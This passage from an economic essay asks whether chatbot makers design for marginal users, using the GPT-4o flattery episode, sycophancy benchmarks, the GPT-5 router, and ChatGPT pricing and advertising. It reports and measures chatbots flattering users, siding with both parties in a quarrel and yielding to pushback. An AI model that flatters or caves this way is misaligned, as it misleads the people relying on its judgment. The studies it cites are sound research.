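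This is the main counterexample to a Vendrov-style explanation of flattery. Under his argument, committed users should be the victims of a design that pleases somebody else, but the people who fought for the agreeable model were attached to it, and many paid for it. Vocal users did not all agree, however, as some objected to being flattered in April and some wanted the warmer model back in August. A study of Reddit discussions, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), also found that some people regard sycophancy as therapeutic.

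The protest is weaker evidence about why GPT-4o was agreeable in the first place. Marginal users stop using a product rather than campaign to save it, so any protest will come mostly from committed users, and a hashtag for bringing back one model will attract the people most attached to it. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. Not everyone was defending flattery, either, since some missed GPT-4o's creativity or a way of working they had spent months refining.

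A defender of Vendrov could reply that a design can first win marginal users and later make them attached to the product. A newcomer might enjoy ChatGPT's praise, return the next day, and after a year of this be posting under #keep4o. HH's effect on daily returns would be the first stage and Wu's long-term users the second. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But this may be because unhappy or lonely people use it more.

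The reply also helps explain why OpenAI gave in so quickly. If the model's warmth accounts for $18 of a committed user's $20 surplus, removing it leaves a surplus of only $2, and the company has to worry about losing a user it could previously take for granted.

Almost every committed user was once undecided, so the same explanation could fit any popular feature. Flattery would support Vendrov's argument in particular only if it did more to retain newcomers than to retain people who had used the product for years. A company could test this by trying a flattering and a plainer version with both groups and comparing how many people return.

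OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. That figure understates demand, because the company had restored GPT-4o only for paying users and had made a newer model the default. Even so, much as Vendrov would predict, OpenAI dropped something that a small, devoted group valued and that barely affected total use, although in this case the group lost the agreeable model.

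### Flattery since GPT-5

By October 2025 OpenAI was worried that it had gone too far. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The same month, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman promised an optional version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI later added styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

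A company under competitive pressure was using its number of daily active users to judge a less flattering product, which is close to what Vendrov describes. But his argument is about a single design for all users. With optional personalities, a user who wants blunt answers can have them without depriving anyone else of a friendlier chatbot, provided that people find and use the setting.

Obvious flattery fell and seems to have stayed down for a while. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in simulated 20-turn conversations. The average intensity of overt praise in ChatGPT was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5. Subtler kinds of flattery have been more persistent. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four chatbots on Reddit conflicts. They counted how often the chatbots validated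 the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's version of events, or sided with both parties when each told their side separately. They compared the consumer apps with the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model.

| Model | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
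| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The tests measure different things, so these percentages don't show that GPT-5's improvement was reversed. Klem and Peters acknowledge that validating someone's feelings or criticizing them gently can be ordinary kindness. Siding with both parties to the same quarrel is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek did it less often in the app (43 percent) than through the API (82 percent).

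Other measurements from 2026 show no steady trend across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that the mean sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than the older Opus 5 in the company's own audit, averaging 1.60 against 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10. That audit looks for unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so it could miss a model that quietly accepts a user's one-sided story.

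How readily a model gives way in an argument depends on how the user argues. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 short exchanges where a user pushed back on an answer. For ten of the models, they compared two kinds of pushback on moral questions: stating the opposite opinion, and disputing the answer without offering one. The models that yielded most to one kind were generally not those that yielded most to the other, with an average correlation of −0.01 between the rankings. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Opus 5 did not give way even on questions where its own answers had varied.

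Opus 5's firmness suggests that competition for users doesn't force every company to build a model that gives in. But Huang and Zhang didn't test the consumer apps, where companies have the most direct reason to please undecided users. Klem and Peters suspect that apps are often more sycophantic because companies instruct them to be warm and supportive, though their study can't isolate the cause. If they are right, companies add some of the flattery after training, through instructions that are much easier to rewrite and A/B-test than the model itself. The selection that Paleka considered weak could then work faster, since a company can try many versions of a prompt in the time it takes to train one new model.

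## Simplified answers, free users and who pays

In August 2025, about a week after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Apoorva Lal published a short economic model of Vendrov's argument on a personal website and applied it to chatbots. Lal is one of the few writers on AI who name Vendrov's essay. In the model, turning up what Lal calls a "slop dial" changes a chatbot from a terse, accurate tool for developers into a chatty confidant whose answers are full of praise, caveats and summaries. Lal expected companies seeking a mass market to turn the dial up, making their products worse for the developers who had championed them first.

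### Lal's model

The derivation here is a reconstruction with fresh symbols. Each person puts a value *a* on belonging to the service, however little they use it, and a value *b* on each hour of use before they start to tire of it. The company chooses a price *p* and a design *s*, which runs from 0 for the original product to 1 for a fully mainstream one. Raising *s* shrinks the value of belonging to (1 − *s*)*a*. It also replaces each person's own taste for the service with a mainstream appeal *m* that is the same for everyone, so an hour becomes worth *v* = (1 − *s*)*b* + *sm*. Someone who spends *h* hours on the service has a surplus of

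(1 − *s*)*a* + *vh* − *ch*²/2 − *p*,

where *c* determines how quickly they tire. One more hour adds *v* − *ch*, so they stop at *h* = *v*/*c*. Putting that back into the formula gives a surplus of (1 − *s*)*a* + *v*²/(2*c*) − *p*, and people join if this is zero or more.

The company earns *p* from each subscriber, plus some advertising revenue for each hour anyone spends on the product, minus the cost of the redesign. Suppose that *c* = 1, *m* = 5 and *p* = 11, and that the company is choosing between the original design and one halfway along the dial.

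| User | Surplus at *s* = 0 | Hours at *s* = 0 | Surplus at *s* = ½ | Hours at *s* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast (*a* = 15, *b* = 1) | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Milder enthusiast (*a* = 12, *b* = 1) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 (leaves) | 0 |
| Mass-market user (*a* = 2, *b* = 4) | −1 (stays out) | 0 | 0.125 | 4.5 |

Under either design, two people subscribe and pay 22 between them, so without advertising the company has no reason to pay for a redesign. If it also earns 1 from advertisers for every hour, the original design brings in 24 and the new one 29.5. This is why Lal treats the decision to carry advertising as the start of the trouble. The example holds the price fixed, but Lal's company can change it. By charging 10.5 for the new design, it could keep all three people.

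The enthusiast who stays spends three times as long on a service that is now worth much less to them. A company that measured only time spent would count the extra time as a success.

Lal expects a rival to serve the neglected enthusiasts by selling something like the original design by subscription, without advertising. The established company can foresee this but can't respond without giving up its advertising revenue, which Lal compares to Clayton Christensen's "innovator's dilemma". The rival may not keep to this model, because once it has grown it faces the same temptation as the established company.

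### Heavy users and light users

In Lal's model the marginal user is a heavy user, unlike the person who opens an app for ten seconds and counts towards DAU. This user more closely resembles Marl on the nights when he scrolls for hours. The devoted early users care about belonging but don't spend much time on the service. Lal acknowledges that the result depends on this assumption.

It matters because the redesign raises hours only for people whose *b* is below *m*, and lowers them for people whose *b* is above it. On a free service funded by advertising, the redesign cuts the hours of an expert with *a* = 2 and *b* = 7 from 7 to 6, while a mass-market user's hours rise from 4 to 4.5. If the service has equal numbers of each, total hours fall, and the company earns more by keeping the design that experts like.

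ChatGPT's users look more like this second case. *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (Doug, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the free users OpenAI hoped to earn money from as infrequent users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 list Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, which differ largely in how much work a subscriber can give to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and its other agents. Few people would pay $500 for a larger allowance if they hardly used the smaller one. Neither source measures hours per user, but both suggest that the most demanding customers are also among the heaviest users.

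Coding agents strain the advertising model in another way. They can do a lot of work while the customer's laptop is asleep, when nobody is there to see an ad.

Lal also leaves out running costs, which are close to zero for one more visit to a social network but not for one more answer from a chatbot. Doug and colleagues point out that a better answer often takes more computing. If an hour of use costs the company more than advertisers pay for it, the company would rather people used the product less. It can also lose money on a heavy user who pays a flat subscription.

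### Did answers get longer?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured excess length, which is one half of the slop dial. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, divided into vague or empty messages such as "help", factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they chose the shortest sufficient reply and counted how many more characters each of 76 models produced. A model's score is the average of its median excess in each of the three groups.

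Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. OpenAI's models got wordier and then terser again. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score of all the models, at 23 extra characters. GPT-4 Turbo scored 253, GPT-4o 167, GPT-5 101 and GPT-5.2 87.

The results for the separate groups are more damaging to Lal's prediction. On one-line coding requests, the typical excess fell from 396 characters with GPT-4o to 21 with GPT-5.2, so the developers Lal expected to suffer got much cleaner answers. On vague messages, it rose from 58 characters to 190. A single verbosity setting can't explain both changes. The newer model adds little for people who know exactly what they want and more for people who don't, which may suit both.

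Borisov and colleagues tested the models through the API with no system prompt, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently. They also included no questions that deserve a long answer, and they counted characters, which doesn't show whether an answer has dropped a difficult qualification.

Padding can also be explained without marginal users. Borisov and colleagues review earlier research which found that the reward models used in training can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing, and that AI judges have the same bias. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep answers short, since the cost of an answer rises roughly in line with its length.

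OpenAI's descriptions of its updates also mostly point towards shorter answers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats, and one in May produced fewer answers that were too long or heavy with bullet points. Another March update cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A model selected for getting people to send another message would be expected to produce such lines, so their appearance gives Lal and Paleka some support. However, OpenAI removed many of them within weeks, after it had started to carry advertising, when Lal's model implies that it should have been pursuing engagement more strongly.

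### The GPT-5 router

An answer can also get simpler because a weaker model writes it, or because the model spends less time on the problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT was a group of models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower "reasoning" model worked through harder ones before replying. A program called a router chose the model for each question.

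Many people thought ChatGPT got worse with GPT-5. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes developers who complained of poorer performance and users who resented losing control over which model they got. But the router was faulty at launch, and OpenAI soon fixed it and raised usage limits, so some of these complaints were about a fault rather than a decision about which users to serve.

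Doug and colleagues thought there had been such a decision. In their view, Plus and Pro subscribers were right to be disappointed, because OpenAI had made the release for its more than 700 million free users. Their explanation is close to Vendrov's argument, although they reach it by asking where OpenAI's future revenue would come from.

But their own figures make it hard to call the release a simplification. More than 99 percent of free users had never used a reasoning model, and the number using one rose sevenfold on the first day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives similar figures from Altman. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. If OpenAI was trying to attract casual users, it did so at first by giving them more careful answers.

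Four months later, in December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder, relaying a WIRED report, cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer and many people wouldn't wait.

If the source is right, this is the clearest case of Vendrov's mechanism in a chatbot. The number of daily active users reflects people who close the app when an answer is slow, but not people who would gladly have waited for a better one.

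OpenAI gave other reasons. It told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and in a release note quoted by Gizmodo it said the change was meant "to maximize choice", since anyone could still select the reasoning model by hand. But under 1 percent of free users were using reasoning models before the router existed, so a manual option was unlikely to reach many of the users who would benefit. Facebook's setting for hiding "like" counts had the same problem. Saving money would also explain the decision, whatever users preferred, because reasoning models cost more to run.

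Paying users also lost some depth. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning model, saying it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It accidentally lowered the Extended setting too, which is meant for people who want the most thorough answers, and took 25 days to restore it. Most people may well be better off with a quick answer to an ordinary question, but the average preference is weak evidence of what the few who had chosen to wait wanted.

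Speed and depth may conflict less in future. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and then add to the answer as it finds more. Users who want a quick answer can stop after the first paragraph, and the rest is there for anyone who wants more detail.

### Charging the demanding users

OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro users, as one would expect of a company with price tiers. In the 100-user example, charging $5 for the $8 feature would earn the company $500 if everyone bought it, compared with $15 from removing it. Each user would be $3 better off than if the company had removed the feature, but would now pay for something that used to be free.

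Tiers also change who is marginal. A company with one free product watches the person about to leave, but a company with several plans must also watch the free user considering Plus and the subscriber wondering whether the $500 plan is worth it. That subscriber is marginal in the strict sense and extremely demanding, so competing for them improves the top-tier product. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), reasoning that people whom ChatGPT really helps will eventually subscribe.

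The protection covers only those who pay. A student who relies on free ChatGPT every day is as committed as any subscriber, but brings in no extra revenue when the answers improve. Tiers can also make the free product worse, since a company that gives too much away has less to sell. In October 2026, paid plans used GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, while Free and Go used GPT-6 Luna. Cost may be the whole reason for that difference, but the difference also gives people a reason to upgrade.

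Charging for use is another way to earn from demanding customers. In Lal's model, if a company charges a fixed fee plus a fee *w* per hour, people use the service for (*v* − *w*)/*c* hours. The company earns from enthusiasts through the fixed fee and from heavy users through the hourly fee, so it has less reason to distort the design for either group. But Lal thinks charging only for use is the worst arrangement, because the company then earns nothing from the value of belonging.

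Varian came to the opposite conclusion about usage charges because he assumed that users benefit from software only by using it. That assumption seems the more realistic one for developers who use a model through the API and pay by the amount of text it processes. They may value reliability, but hardly a sense of belonging. They also see the price of padding on their bills. Klem and Peters found three of their four chatbots less sycophantic through the API than in the consumer app, which is at least consistent with this.

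### Advertising and time spent

Lal wrote that the makers of the leading chatbots were all close to turning to advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that ads would appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive plans would have none. Doug and colleagues had correctly guessed that OpenAI would find a way to earn money from free users, but they were wrong about the method. They expected commissions on purchases, with the router using more computing on questions that were worth more to sellers, such as a search for a drink-driving lawyer. They thought display ads unlikely, partly because the AI search company Perplexity had tried them without much success. OpenAI withdrew the router from free users before showing them any ads.

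OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, that it covered 89 countries, and that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users.

A billion dollars a year is less than a dollar for each of the more than one billion people who used ChatGPT each week in August, though many of them were on plans or in countries without ads. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. So far, persuading one free user to subscribe is worth far more to OpenAI than getting that user to see a few more ads, which weakens the incentive in Lal's model. That incentive could strengthen as ads take up more of the product. In September OpenAI began testing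 "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad.

*ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports another test, in which ads appear while ChatGPT is working on an answer. If the format succeeds, OpenAI will earn money while users wait for slow answers, so it will have a reason to tolerate the delays that reportedly caused the router to fail.

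When it announced the ads, OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A critical column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls this the hardest of the company's advertising pledges to keep. If OpenAI keeps it, the part of Lal's model in which advertising leads to a worse design applies much less. Still, ads below answers earn money per answer rather than per minute, so a company could encourage people to send more messages without measuring time spent.

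The pledge doesn't address Vendrov's version of the argument, which is about daily active users. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show this, but the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering also raised daily returns.

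OpenAI also says that ads don't influence answers, and in March 2026 it reported that they hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust. Even if both statements are true, advertising can still change a chatbot by affecting which version of the model the company decides to release.

### A different product for each user

ChatGPT's design increasingly varies between users, whereas Vendrov and Lal both assume that everyone gets the same one. OpenAI offers different styles, and by mid-2026 it also let people on paid plans pick a model and turn automatic switching on or off. The default model adapts to users too. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, personalized its answers more and used fewer gratuitous emoji. The enhanced personalization went first to Plus and Pro subscribers.

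In the three-person example, a company that could set the dial separately for each person would leave it at 0 for the two enthusiasts and turn it halfway up for the mass-market user. All three would subscribe, each with a design meant for them, and the company would collect 33 instead of 22.

This result no longer holds if the company earns 1 in advertising revenue for every hour of use. It would still leave the milder enthusiast's dial at 0, because that person would otherwise quit, but it would turn up the dial for the keener one, who stays either way and whose hours rise from 1 to 3. The most committed of the three users is then the only one worse off than under the original design, and the company has worked out from their behaviour that this user will stay anyway. Doctorow's "twiddling" is the same practice on platforms that adjust prices for each person.

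OpenAI hasn't said that it personalizes answers to keep people talking, and doing so would break its pledge on time spent. It does personalize ads, but only for people who opt in, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. For those who decline, OpenAI chooses ads by the topic of the current conversation, their general location and their type of device.
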